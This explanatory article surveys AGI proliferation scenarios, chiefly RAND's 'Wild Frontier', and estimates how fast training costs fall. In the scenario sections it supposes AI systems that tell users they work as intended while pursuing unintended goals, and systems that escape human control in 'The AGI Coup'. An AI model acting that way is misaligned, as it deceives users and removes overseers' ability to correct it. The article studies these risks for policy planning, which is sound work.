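# Scenarios of widespread AGI proliferation: cheap development, nonstate actors and the strain on states

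## What a proliferation scenario is

An AI proliferation scenario describes a future in which many actors can build or run advanced AI, and how governments would fare in it. Proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, is the spread of that ability, whether or not anyone intended it. Government offices, think tanks and independent researchers write such scenarios mainly so that officials can think through a situation before they face it.

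Many of the scenarios concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for the American policy research organization RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. They assume that AGI is possible and would be transformative, without trying to prove that it is coming, and examine how it would affect the balance of power between states.

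These scenarios include nonstate actors, meaning any person or organization that is not a government, such as a company, a criminal group, a political movement or someone working alone. Scenario writers expect lawful nonstate actors, as well as criminal ones, to cause problems for governments, since even a legitimate company can do so by suddenly automating its workforce.

### Scenarios and forecasts

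A forecast states what will probably happen. Forecasters usually take a historical trend and project it forward, often with high, medium and low variants. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook for policy teams from the British Government Office for Science, notes that this approach is weak over long periods because the variants change only the inputs, while the way the whole system works may also change.

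A scenario writer states some assumptions, which need not be likely, and works out what would follow if they held. Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for impact rather than probability, arguing that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation, and they warn that none of them is a prediction. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for British officials, gives no estimates of likelihood. It treats some uncertainty as too deep for more data or a probability calculation to resolve, although forecasters do assign probabilities to such questions.

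Unlike a forecast, a scenario for 2030 does not fail just because 2030 turns out differently. Critics can instead question whether its assumptions are plausible and whether the consequences follow from them. RAND's assumption-based planning focuses on the assumptions. Analysts list what a plan or story depends on, then look for signposts, which are early signs that one of those assumptions is failing. Pavel and colleagues drew on this method and also tested their drafts in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They concede that most of the interviewees were AI experts, so the scenarios may lean toward technical factors and inherit the experts' blind spots. Detail can also mislead readers, because each detail a writer adds makes a story more vivid but less probable, since one more thing has to come true.

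In backcasting, by contrast, participants start from a future they would like and describe how the world could have got there. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-day backcasting workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants, including two former members of Congress, received two descriptions of a flourishing world in 2045 and had to come up with the events that led to it, starting with 2025 to 2030.

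### How writers build a set of scenarios

Scenario writers usually produce several scenarios. The Government Office for Science's handbook describes the usual procedure. The team lists the drivers, which are trends that could shape the subject, and rates each one for importance and uncertainty. Every scenario assumes the same outcome for important drivers whose outcome is fairly certain. The scenarios differ in how the important but hard-to-predict drivers, called critical uncertainties, turn out.

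For each critical uncertainty, the team writes down two opposite outcomes, both extreme but plausible, as the ends of an axis. Crossing two axes gives a grid with four corners. The United Nations Development Programme's *Creative approach 2x2 scenarios*, for example, crosses the pace of technological adoption with the level of social cohesion. Fast adoption gives an inclusive digital society if cohesion is high, and a world of tech elites and marginalized communities if it is low. Slow adoption gives a stagnant society that is either united or divided. The team then names each corner and writes a narrative for it, covering areas such as work, politics and daily life. According to the handbook, the names should not reveal which future the writers prefer. It is not clear that RAND's title "The Wild Frontier" follows this rule.

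The two axes should be independent, or some corners of the grid will describe worlds that could not exist. This is hard to achieve in practice. RAND's grid crosses how centralized AGI development is with who gains power from it, and Pavel and colleagues admit that the two are connected, because no single country can easily dominate if training becomes cheap.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 possible combinations. To narrow them down, a team can use morphological analysis, comparing every outcome with every other and ruling out pairs that could not occur together. The Government Office for Science used this method to reduce 32 combinations to five scenarios for its first AI set, with experts voting on the final choice. Teams choose the final scenarios for contrast, so the share of bad futures in a set does not indicate how likely a bad future is.

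### Weights, copies and compute

Proliferation scenarios involve the spread of model weights, the very large collection of numbers that developers adjust during training until an AI model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training.

A model that costs $100 million to train is stored as a file. If it has 500 billion weights of two bytes each, the file is one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing. Pavel and colleagues argue that AGI weights and the tools for using them are mostly software, which people can easily upload and download, so a powerful model will probably spread if its owner lets it. A thief can also spread it without the owner's agreement.

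An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the related term "open foundation models" in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* for models whose architecture and parameters are public, so that users can inspect, modify and run them. Modification matters in the scenarios because users can remove the developer's safeguards.

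Nuclear weapons are the standard comparison. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* attributes whatever success nuclear controls have had to a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. A file of model weights has no such bottleneck, though the machines that run it do to some extent. Training and running a model require computing power, or compute, which comes from specialized chips that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and supply with electricity. Analysts often measure compute in FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations performed.

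### Three different costs

Claims that AI is becoming more expensive and claims that it is becoming cheaper are often both right, because they refer to different costs.

The cost of AI can mean three things. The first is the cost of building a new frontier model, one that advances on the most capable existing systems. This cost has been rising, and the policy researcher Helen Toner notes that the computing clusters that train such models may contain hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips. The second is the cost of training a new model to a level that somebody has already reached. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner stresses that this cost drops dramatically over time, even as the cost of frontier models rises. The third is the cost of running a copy of an existing model.

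The $100 million model shows how much these can differ. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of matching it halves every year. After three years, a newcomer could train an equivalent for $12.5 million, while the original developer might be spending $1 billion on a successor. Anyone who had obtained the original file would pay only for the chips and electricity to run it. That expense grows with use, so a gang with one rented server would get much less work out of the same file than a company with a data center.

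Matching an older model becomes cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms require less compute, and knowledge of what works spreads. A newcomer can also learn from the older model directly through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to reproduce the behavior of a "teacher". According to an analysis in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, distillation lets developers acquire capabilities for less than training from scratch would cost, but outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a given effort yields.

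Matching an existing AI capability becomes cheaper over time, but this does not by itself close the gap between small actors and large ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish two effects of the same technical progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance each year, which also helps the largest investors. By the time a second group reaches a capability, the leader has usually moved beyond it.

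Whether that lead offers any protection depends on the danger. Toner distinguishes concerns about the frontier from concerns about a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. A lead does not stop the novice from using that capability, although it may help the defenders. AGI, as RAND defines it, is also a fixed level of capability. The first AGI might be enormously expensive to build and the hundredth fairly cheap, but by then the builder of the first might have a stronger system.

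### The chain from cheap AI to strained states

The proliferation scenarios differ in setting and tone, but they share a sequence of steps:

1. Advanced AI becomes cheap to develop, or easy to copy.
2. The capability reaches many actors.
3. Those actors use it for different ends at the same time.
4. The combined effects stretch the resources of governments.

Each step can fail, which lowers the odds of the whole chain. If every step has a 70 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 24 percent chance.

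Either cheap development or easy copying is enough to start the chain. Cheap development requires the cost of matching an existing model to fall far enough, and chips to be on sale to any buyer. Easy copying requires a developer to publish the weights of a very capable model or fail to guard them, and it is enough even if training stays ruinously expensive. Neither happens in the "Cold War 2" scenario described by Pavel and colleagues. The means of developing AGI are relatively available there, but the work remains so capital-intensive that only large firms and states can do it, and the United States and China become rivals.

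A low price is not quite enough for the capability to reach many actors. They must also want it, have the skill and compute to use it, and get past any controls. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, models each actor as weighing the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, so controls can weaken even if the policy behind them does not change.

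The claim that many actors then pursue different ends at once rests on more assumptions than it seems to. Their aims must conflict with each other or with the government's. AI must also give them real uplift, meaning that they perform a task better with it than with the other tools they have. Sytsma observes that turning an AI capability into a harm takes further inputs specific to that harm, which may stay scarce after the models have become common. Timing matters too. Pavel and colleagues mention disruptions such as rapid automation by companies, sophisticated cyberattacks by criminals and aggression by hostile states. Governments have faced each kind before, but Pavel and colleagues see the danger in having to face several together. This can happen without any coordination if the technology arrives everywhere within a short period.

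Finally, the strain on governments depends on state capacity, the ability to enforce law, raise revenue, provide services and respond to crises. The assumption is that demands on this capacity grow faster than AI expands it. Part of this assumption is fairly well supported, since *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that government oversight of AI development by ever-smaller actors would be difficult and undesirable. But a government that cannot supervise every developer is not necessarily in trouble, just as most states function without being able to supervise every computer owner.

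The outcome depends heavily on the offense–defense balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders at equal effort, and scenario writers make different assumptions about it. In "Open Frontier", a scenario from the Government Office for Science, offensive uses generally outpace defenses and cause serious harm, even though AI progress has slowed and the systems still fall short of people at important cognitive tasks. The chain therefore does not strictly require AGI. In RAND's most hopeful scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, defenses keep pace, and wide deployment makes protection against cyberattacks cheaper. "Rising Choir", one of two futures that Lempert and colleagues presented at their workshop, goes further and imagines a highly decentralized society in which AI supports local production and direct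 democracy. The workshop's organizers asked for a happy ending, so the scenario is not evidence that one is likely. But it describes a world where powerful AI is widespread and public institutions work better because of it, which would be impossible if the chain's last two steps followed automatically from the first two.

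## RAND's "Wild Frontier" scenario

"The Wild Frontier" is the third of eight scenarios in the July 2025 RAND report by Pavel and colleagues. In this scenario, AGI is cheap and easy to develop, and governments cannot stop it from spreading. States, companies, criminals and political radicals all acquire it, and the United States and its rivals both lose power. The four-paragraph vignette describes this world in general terms, without dates, named groups or particular events.

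### How RAND developed it

Pavel and colleagues found little theory on AGI and geopolitics in the academic literature, so they also read statements from companies, journalists and technologists. They drafted a few scenarios, showed them to their 26 interviewees, and revised and expanded the set. Each of the final eight scenarios consists of a vignette and a discussion of the assumptions behind it, in keeping with assumption-based planning.

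The draft scenario closest to the Wild Frontier was titled "Anarchy". In it, nonstate actors use AGI and bring about a "neomedieval" world of weakened states, fragmented societies and informal warfare. (Medieval kings shared power with lords, towns and the church.) In the final Wild Frontier scenario, governments and large companies have AGI too, and the trouble comes from so many actors using it at once.

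The interview guide asks each expert which of the draft futures is most likely, but Pavel and colleagues publish only a summary of themes, not a tally of the answers. The interviewees were unsure what resources building AGI would take, and so how many actors could do it. Many expected a few AGI systems to be easier to govern than a large number. Virtually all worried that society would not be resilient enough to cope with even an aligned AGI, meaning one that reliably does what people intend. This worry is the closest the report comes to evidence for the scenario's last step, in which states buckle, but it shows only what a group of mostly AI experts feared when commenting on the drafts.

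Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the eight scenarios do not cover every possible future, and that a scenario loses value if its assumptions prove false.

### Two rows and four columns

The final scenarios are arranged in a grid. The rows show whether AGI development is decentralized, with many actors in a close race, or centralized, with one actor in the lead. The columns show what happens to the balance of power.

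| | The United States gains power | U.S. adversaries gain power | Both lose power | AGI development halts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Many developers** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One leading developer** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Power in these scenarios is relative, and the baseline is a country's position before AGI. "Cold War 2" appears under "U.S. adversaries gain power" because the United States starts ahead of China and ends up roughly level with it. Similarly, a government in the Wild Frontier could grow richer and still lose power if companies and armed groups gained more.

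Pavel and colleagues call how centralized AGI development is perhaps the most crucial factor. High computing requirements, export controls (limits on selling advanced chips abroad) and restrictions on who may develop AI all favor a few developers, while a breakthrough that sharply reduces the resources needed would favor many. Sharing research could centralize development if it happens within a closed coalition, or spread it if it happens in an open community.

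The columns are less conventional, because scenario axes are usually both unpredictable causes and RAND's second axis is a result. RAND needed a world with many AGI developers in which both the United States and its adversaries lose power, and wrote the Wild Frontier to fit. The weakening of states is therefore closer to a premise of the scenario than to a finding. The other three scenarios in the same row also start with many developers but end differently.

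### What happens in the scenario

Governments first lose control of advanced chips. Export controls fail and new manufacturers quickly learn to make the chips, so almost anyone can buy them.

The vignette offers three possible ways for the models to spread: a developer publishes the weights of a very powerful model, somebody steals them, or AGI proves cheaper and easier to develop than people had expected. In discussing their assumptions, however, Pavel and colleagues concentrate on the third, arguing that leaders cannot keep smaller actors from catching up because AGI becomes easier to replicate as people understand it better. This assumption is stronger than the scenario requires, since a leaked model would be enough if the chips to run it were on the market.

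Once the models are in circulation, states use them to seek military and geopolitical advantage, companies deploy AGI quickly because they fear their competitors, and nonstate groups pursue their own goals. A company that automates its offices to keep up can leave its government supporting the workers who lost their jobs.

Accidents add to the strain on states. Some actors build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning machines that far outperform humans in every field. The leading developers try to keep it under control, but more risk-tolerant ones train and deploy dangerous systems. People also routinely give AGI tasks that are too complicated for any human to check. Some systems malfunction and damage critical infrastructure. A system might also tell its users that it is working as intended while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Safety standards do little to prevent this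 because they have to work for every developer, including the most careless, and because competition rewards speed.

States' resources come under increasing stress as they confront nonstate actors that have suddenly become more capable. The vignette ends with states losing power as AGI distributes it more widely.

In this ending, governments run short of money, staff and attention, and they also lose power relative to everybody else. Pavel and colleagues do not separate these two claims, but either could be true without the other. A government could lose power to its largest companies while its tax revenue rose sharply, or it could use up its money and staff repairing power grids without anyone else becoming more powerful.

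### Which assumptions are decisive

The other scenarios help to show what the Wild Frontier depends on, although they usually differ from it in several respects at once.

The clearest comparison is with "Cold War 2", where AGI stays as expensive to develop as advanced AI is today. The United States and China each try to deny the other the research and resources for AGI, but both fail and end up with roughly equivalent systems. Controls on technology are therefore ineffective in this scenario too, at least against a superpower, but the cost keeps radicals and criminal gangs from developing AGI.

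"Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" is harder to use as a test of whether the offense–defense balance is what separates a hopeful world from the Wild Frontier. Several countries have AGI in this scenario, and defense keeps pace with offense. But the United States and its allies also restrict adversaries' access to chips, data and other inputs, developers make their systems reliable, and American companies and public agencies adopt AGI quickly. None of the eight scenarios describes a world in which defense keeps pace while chips and models spread without control, which would be the most informative case for judging whether good defenses are enough.

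In "The New '90s", AI favors the attacker because it is much better at finding weaknesses in software than at fixing them. The U.S. government sees the danger, takes direct control of AI development and decides against wide diffusion. Foreign developers fall more than a year behind. An offensive advantage therefore does not lead to the Wild Frontier by itself. It can give a government a reason to centralize the technology, provided that the government notices in time and the inputs are still scarce enough to control. Pavel and colleagues do not specify the offense–defense balance in the Wild Frontier, but the harm that criminals and radicals do there implies that defenders are struggling.

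Timing also separates the Wild Frontier from "The Corked Bottle". In that scenario, an AI system malfunctions on a large scale, perhaps damaging critical infrastructure, and the shock leads countries to sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets inspectors monitor their data centers. A similar accident can happen in the Wild Frontier, but it changes nothing. In "The Corked Bottle", the accident comes early, when AGI is still so hard to develop that only a few governments need to agree. The treaty keeps AGI away from nonstate actors, although the United States and China both secretly break it and continue development.

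Two scenarios in the bottom row of the grid show that states can run into serious trouble without proliferation. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China dominates, AGI has not become cheap for everyone, and disinformation, unemployment and unrest strain the U.S. government's resources. In "The AGI Coup", a few rich companies develop AGI, the systems escape human control, and governments lose power to them. Proliferation might even prevent one scenario, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", in which China considers military action because it fears falling permanently behind the United States. Pavel and colleagues note that this scenario would probably not arise if AGI spread to many actors regardless of anyone's controls, though other tensions would.

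"Authoritarian Advantage" also contains the best argument against the Wild Frontier's ending. In that scenario, AGI strengthens a government by improving surveillance and the allocation of resources, and by giving a dictator honest advice that human subordinates are afraid to give. Governments in the Wild Frontier have AGI as well, and nothing in the vignette prevents them from using it to collect taxes, investigate crimes or repair networks. States would end up weaker only if AGI helped their challengers more than it helped them. Pavel and colleagues assume this without explaining why.

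### The comparison with cyber operations

Pavel and colleagues support the Wild Frontier scenario with two analogies. In the first, they compare AGI to cyber operations, in which many states and nonstate actors can damage networks and infrastructure around the world. They cite no source for this and do not develop it.

The analogy works well for the spread of the technology. Hacking tools, like model weights, are files that cost almost nothing to copy. Someone with little skill can use an expert's tool against a target in another country. Governments also have to deal with criminals, activists and foreign intelligence services at the same time, which is the pattern the scenario describes.

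The comparison with hacking works less well for the decline of states. Hacking has been common for decades and has done a lot of damage, but it has not caused a general loss of state power. Many of the most capable hackers work for governments. Access to tools has not made a gang the equal of an intelligence agency, which has more people, money and time.

Whether AGI would be different depends on why states have coped. One reason may be that defenders benefit from the same discoveries as attackers, since everyone can repair a flaw once it is public. This could also hold for AGI, and the cheap protection in "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" relies on something similar. Another possible reason is that purely digital attacks have limited effects and skilled people are scarce. In that case AGI could make a large difference, because by RAND's definition it can do any intellectual task,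 so it would supply the skill and could help plan attacks that are not digital. But a government with many chips could still run far more copies of the same model than a gang could, and RAND does not discuss this advantage in the scenario.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons in the 1960s

The second analogy is with American fears of nuclear proliferation, especially after China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. At the time, it seemed possible that many other states would follow. Pavel and colleagues cite "Blasts from the Past", an article by the historian Francis J. Gavin about the debate within President Lyndon Johnson's administration over how to respond.

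The best-known prediction came shortly before the Chinese test. In *The President's News Conference* of March 21, Kennedy (1963) took a question about the long failure to agree on a nuclear test ban. According to a summary on the history site Realtime1960s, he replied that without an agreement, 10 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In The Atlantic's *A Nuclear Nightmare Averted*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison quotes a higher figure from Kennedy, who saw a possibility that a president in the 1970s would face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the bomb. Allison writes that most analysts then shared this view because they expected countries to build nuclear weapons once they had the technology.

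China was the fifth country to acquire nuclear weapons. More than sixty years later, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built nuclear weapons in the 1980s and later gave them up.

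Kennedy's figure was a reasonable estimate of how many countries could build the bomb. Allison lists 13 that started nuclear weapons programs they had the technical capability to complete, then stopped, among them Sweden, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan. Together with the nine current nuclear states and South Africa, they make 23, which is within Kennedy's range, although some, such as Iraq, were still trying long after the 1970s. Kennedy did not anticipate how many countries would decide against building the bomb or be forced not to. There could be a similar gap between how many actors are able to build AGI and how many do, if the reasons for restraint also apply to it.

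The Atlantic article gives several of these reasons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for the same promise from their rivals and help with peaceful nuclear energy. The United States promised to defend its allies, so they had less need of a bomb. Iran faced credible military threats, and the 1991 Gulf War exposed and destroyed Iraq's secret program. All this took sustained work by powerful governments. Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that efforts to control nuclear proliferation were central to American grand strategy for decades, alongside containing the Soviet Union and promoting political and economic liberalization.

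Most of these reasons carry over poorly to the Wild Frontier:

- **The bargain.** A state could renounce the bomb and keep its nuclear power stations. With AGI, the system that runs a factory may be the same one that plans an attack, so giving up the dangerous technology would mean giving up the useful one.
- **Guarantees and threats.** Kennedy was counting nations. A government can offer an ally protection, or threaten an enemy's territory, but a political movement with members in thirty countries cannot join a treaty or an alliance, and it may have no territory to threaten. Governments would have to control such groups through the countries where they operate.
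- **Physical bottlenecks.** Every new nuclear state has had to obtain its own enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas a copied model needs only chips and electricity. South Africa could dismantle its weapons, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

An earlier RAND paper with some of the same contributors, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), says that AI lacks the chokepoints of the nuclear regime, that strategies of pure denial will not work, and that governments should concentrate on limiting the harm. It describes computing power as widely available to companies large and small. The 2025 report is more hopeful about control, at least in principle, because it treats chips as something that export controls can keep in few hands. If that is right, the supply of chips is a bottleneck for AGI, and the Wild Frontier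 arises only when that bottleneck fails.

The 2023 paper also predicts less severe consequences. It expects the ability to create powerful AI applications to become increasingly widespread, and people to do wonderful or terrible things with it depending on their intentions, but it predicts that humanity will muddle through as it has with earlier technologies. Although the paper is about AI less powerful than AGI, it shows that researchers can accept the Wild Frontier's premise that AI will spread widely without accepting the consequences the scenario describes.

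Kennedy made his warning in the 1960s so stark because he wanted to prompt action, and the action that followed helped make it wrong. AGI might fail to spread widely for the same reason, and the scenario would still have been useful. The limited spread of nuclear weapons is not guaranteed to last, either. The German broadcaster DW reports that SIPRI's researchers see more governments relying on nuclear weapons for their defense again, and that they cite Finland and Sweden, both now in NATO. Neither country has built a bomb, but Sweden is on Allison's list of countries that once turned away from building one.

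### No odds, dates or measure of stress

Pavel and colleagues assign no probabilities to their eight scenarios. Officials therefore cannot use the report to decide which scenario to prepare for first, or how much to spend preparing for the Wild Frontier compared with, say, "Cold War 2".

The lack of dates is a bigger problem for this scenario than for most of the others, because the strain on governments comes from facing many disruptions at once. States could retrain workers, secure their networks and rewrite their laws if AGI spread over twenty years, but not if it spread in one. Pavel and colleagues cite a survey that put the chance of machines automating all human tasks by 2047 at 50 percent. They do not say how long AGI would then take to spread from its first developer to everyone else, which matters more in this scenario than when it arrives.

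The report also provides no way to measure stress, since the vignette does not specify which resources run short or how much strain counts as a loss of power. Possible tests include whether the government can still restore electricity within days of an attack, or whether large companies can ignore its laws. Without such tests, almost any difficult period would fit the description. The discussion of simultaneous disruptions is also about the United States, which has more money and computing power than nearly any other country. A poor state with few chips would presumably reach its limits much sooner, but the report does not cover one.

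Assumption-based planning is supposed to yield signposts, but the section on the Wild Frontier lists none. Readers can still infer several from the vignette, including new producers of advanced chips, the theft or publication of a leading model's weights, and small groups matching recent frontier systems on small budgets. An observer could watch for all of these well before AGI exists.

### Eight worlds on different axes

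*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026), also divides the future into eight scenarios. Sullivan was the U.S. national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman is a law student who used to build AI systems for the government. They ask three questions with two possible answers each: whether AI progresses to superintelligence or stays "bounded and jagged" (impressive but limited and uneven), whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. They work out the results, including who wins, only after setting these conditions, which makes their grid a better test of what happens when breakthroughs are easy to copy.

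Easy copying leads to four quite different worlds, and it produces something like RAND's scenario only in combination with very powerful AI and a race. World Three, described as all-out proliferation, is the closest to the Wild Frontier, with superintelligence possible and China racing. In World Four superintelligence is also possible, but China is not racing, and the United States briefly leads alone. The other two worlds have no superintelligence. In World Seven the United States and China compete to spread their systems abroad, and in World Eight AI resembles many earlier technologies, with open-source models probably dominant.

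World Three also includes an economic problem that the Wild Frontier vignette lacks. If competitors can copy every breakthrough at once, investors lose their profits and many frontier companies fail. This could slow the development of more powerful systems, although it would not remove those already in circulation. In another scenario, Pavel and colleagues observe that private firms may struggle to fund AGI if it brings no commercial benefit, but they do not apply this point to a world where everyone has AGI and nobody can charge much for it.

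Governments in World Three have more options as well. Sullivan and Feldman recommend spending on resilience, meaning cyber defenses, biosecurity and sturdier infrastructure, while continuing to race so that no rival gets even a short lead. They expect the danger from nonstate actors to make an agreement between Washington and Beijing somewhat more likely. They also point out that the value of export controls depends on why copying is easy. If China has its own supply of advanced chips, the controls are essentially useless. If copying is easy because of theft, distillation or the spread of know-how, a chip shortage can still delay rivals. RAND's vignette allows for both explanations but makes chips plentiful from the start, so the case in which a shortage causes delay never arises.

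Their grid is less informative about nonstate actors, because the question about copying mainly concerns how fast a rival such as China can catch up. A breakthrough that China can reproduce in six months may still be far beyond a criminal group.

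## A forecast of how fast powerful AI gets cheap

RAND's "Wild Frontier" and Sullivan and Feldman's World Three both start from AI that is easy to reproduce, but neither gives a price or a date. Felix Choussat tries to estimate the price and the date in two 2025 essays, *AI and Cheap Weapons* and *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*.

In the first essay, Choussat argues that AI could lower the cost of weapons that depend mainly on know-how by supplying expertise. Nuclear weapons would stay expensive because they also require enriched uranium and heavy industry. His example of a group that lacked know-how is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had plenty of money but misunderstood the weapons it was trying to make. Choussat assumes that a capable AI could have supplied the missing knowledge, and researchers have begun to test this assumption in trials with novices.

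In the second essay, Choussat estimates what such an AI would cost. He imagines a model that gives expert advice in every branch of science, and puts the compute needed to train it at about 10^35 FLOP, ten billion times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Nobody could pay for that today. He expects that a leading laboratory could afford it by the early 2030s, and that the cost of a comparable model will fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of that decade.

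Choussat also thinks that cheap training makes theft easier, since every new developer is another target. In his fictional scenario, set in 2035, a startup raises $110 million to train an AI biologist for drug discovery. It takes reasonable precautions, but hackers steal an executive's login and copy the weights. The weights are sold and resold online for months until one of the buyers publishes them. Choussat concludes that powerful AI will spread unless governments intervene forcefully.

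### Cheaper for everyone, including the leaders

The reasoning behind the forecast is the same as in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Pilz, Heim and Brown treat training as two conversions, from money to compute and from compute to performance:

performance = f_a( f_h( investment ) )

The inner function, f_h (hardware), gives the compute that a sum of money buys. The outer function, f_a (algorithms), gives the performance that this compute yields. Both improve over time, so the same performance takes less money (the access effect) and the same money buys more performance (the performance effect).

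Image recognition shows how large the access effect can be. Training a classifier to label pictures from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017. By 2021 it cost $5, which a hobbyist could afford. But anyone with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could use the better methods and chips to train a more accurate classifier.

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe how a hypothetical "Capability X" becomes available first to a large investor, then to a company with a moderate budget, and eventually to an individual. They start by assuming that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from new techniques, but the leaders have increased their spending much faster than anyone else. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The gap between the leader and the individual can therefore widen even as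 the individual gains access to more capable AI.

The gap between leaders and followers closes if performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times a student's budget can hardly do better than the student. A dangerous capability with such a ceiling is the worst case for proliferation, because the leaders cannot stay ahead.

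### Calculating the fall in cost

A short formula turns the access effect into dates. If it costs C0 to train a model to a fixed level today, then after t years it costs

C(t) = C0 / (a × h)^t

Here a is the factor by which better algorithms reduce the compute required each year, and h is the factor by which better hardware increases compute per dollar each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown report that the price performance of AI chips has doubled about every two years, which makes h about 1.4.

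If a model costs $100 million and a is 3, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, to $24 million after one year and $5.7 million after two, and reaches $1 million after about 3.2 years. If a is 6, the cost falls by a factor of 8.4 each year and reaches $1 million after about 2.2 years. Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress therefore cuts the wait by about a third.

Past cases fit the lower value. The price of the ImageNet classifier fell at least 200-fold in four years, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Dividing by 1.4 for hardware puts a at about 2.7. In 2022, two years after GPT-3's release, the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the original cost. That is a factor of 3.2 a year, which puts a at about 2.3. The formula makes the decline look smoother than it is, since algorithmic improvements usually arrive as separate innovations, as Pilz, Heim and Brown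 point out.

C0 covers only the compute for the training run. A developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, which may not get cheaper at the same rate.

### How fast algorithms improve

Most of the disagreement is about a. Newer estimates are higher than 3, but they are also much less certain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The work came from Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, and Google DeepMind. To separate algorithms from compute, they looked at families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe in several sizes. Within a family, only compute can explain why the larger models do better. This gave them an equation:

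capability = k × log(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability improves with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The range around this figure is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama. Their estimate was a factor of 4 for Llama 2 but 20 for Llama 3.1, and they could not explain the difference. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms of their time, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

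They left distilled models out of their analysis, although distillation is one of the cheapest ways to catch up. They also assumed that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. If new methods help mainly in very large training runs, a small group gains less than the average rate of improvement implies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, takes a more direct approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, the analysis measures how fast the lowest amount of compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold. The author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent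 chance that it lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

In the comments on the full post, the author prefers the median because a few unusual models affect it less. The data lack many proprietary models, whose developers do not disclose how much compute they used. The author thinks this omission makes the estimate too low, if anything.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms (a) | Time for the cost to fall from $100 million to $1 million |
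| --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of Ho and colleagues (hardware progress only) | 1 | 13.7 years |
| Earlier research on 2012–2023 | 3 | 3.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, leading models | 6 | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9 | 1.8 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.0 year |

The times in the table assume that h stays at 1.4. On those times, the dispute over the highest estimates has little practical importance, since a government would have about a year to prepare either way. Whether progress in algorithms could nearly stop matters far more, because cheaper chips alone would take more than a decade to bring the same model within reach of a small company.

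### The price of an AI scientist

The formula requires a starting cost, which for an AI that does not exist yet depends on a guess about how much compute it will take. Choussat takes his estimate of 10^35 FLOP from Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), whose method also underlies Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*.

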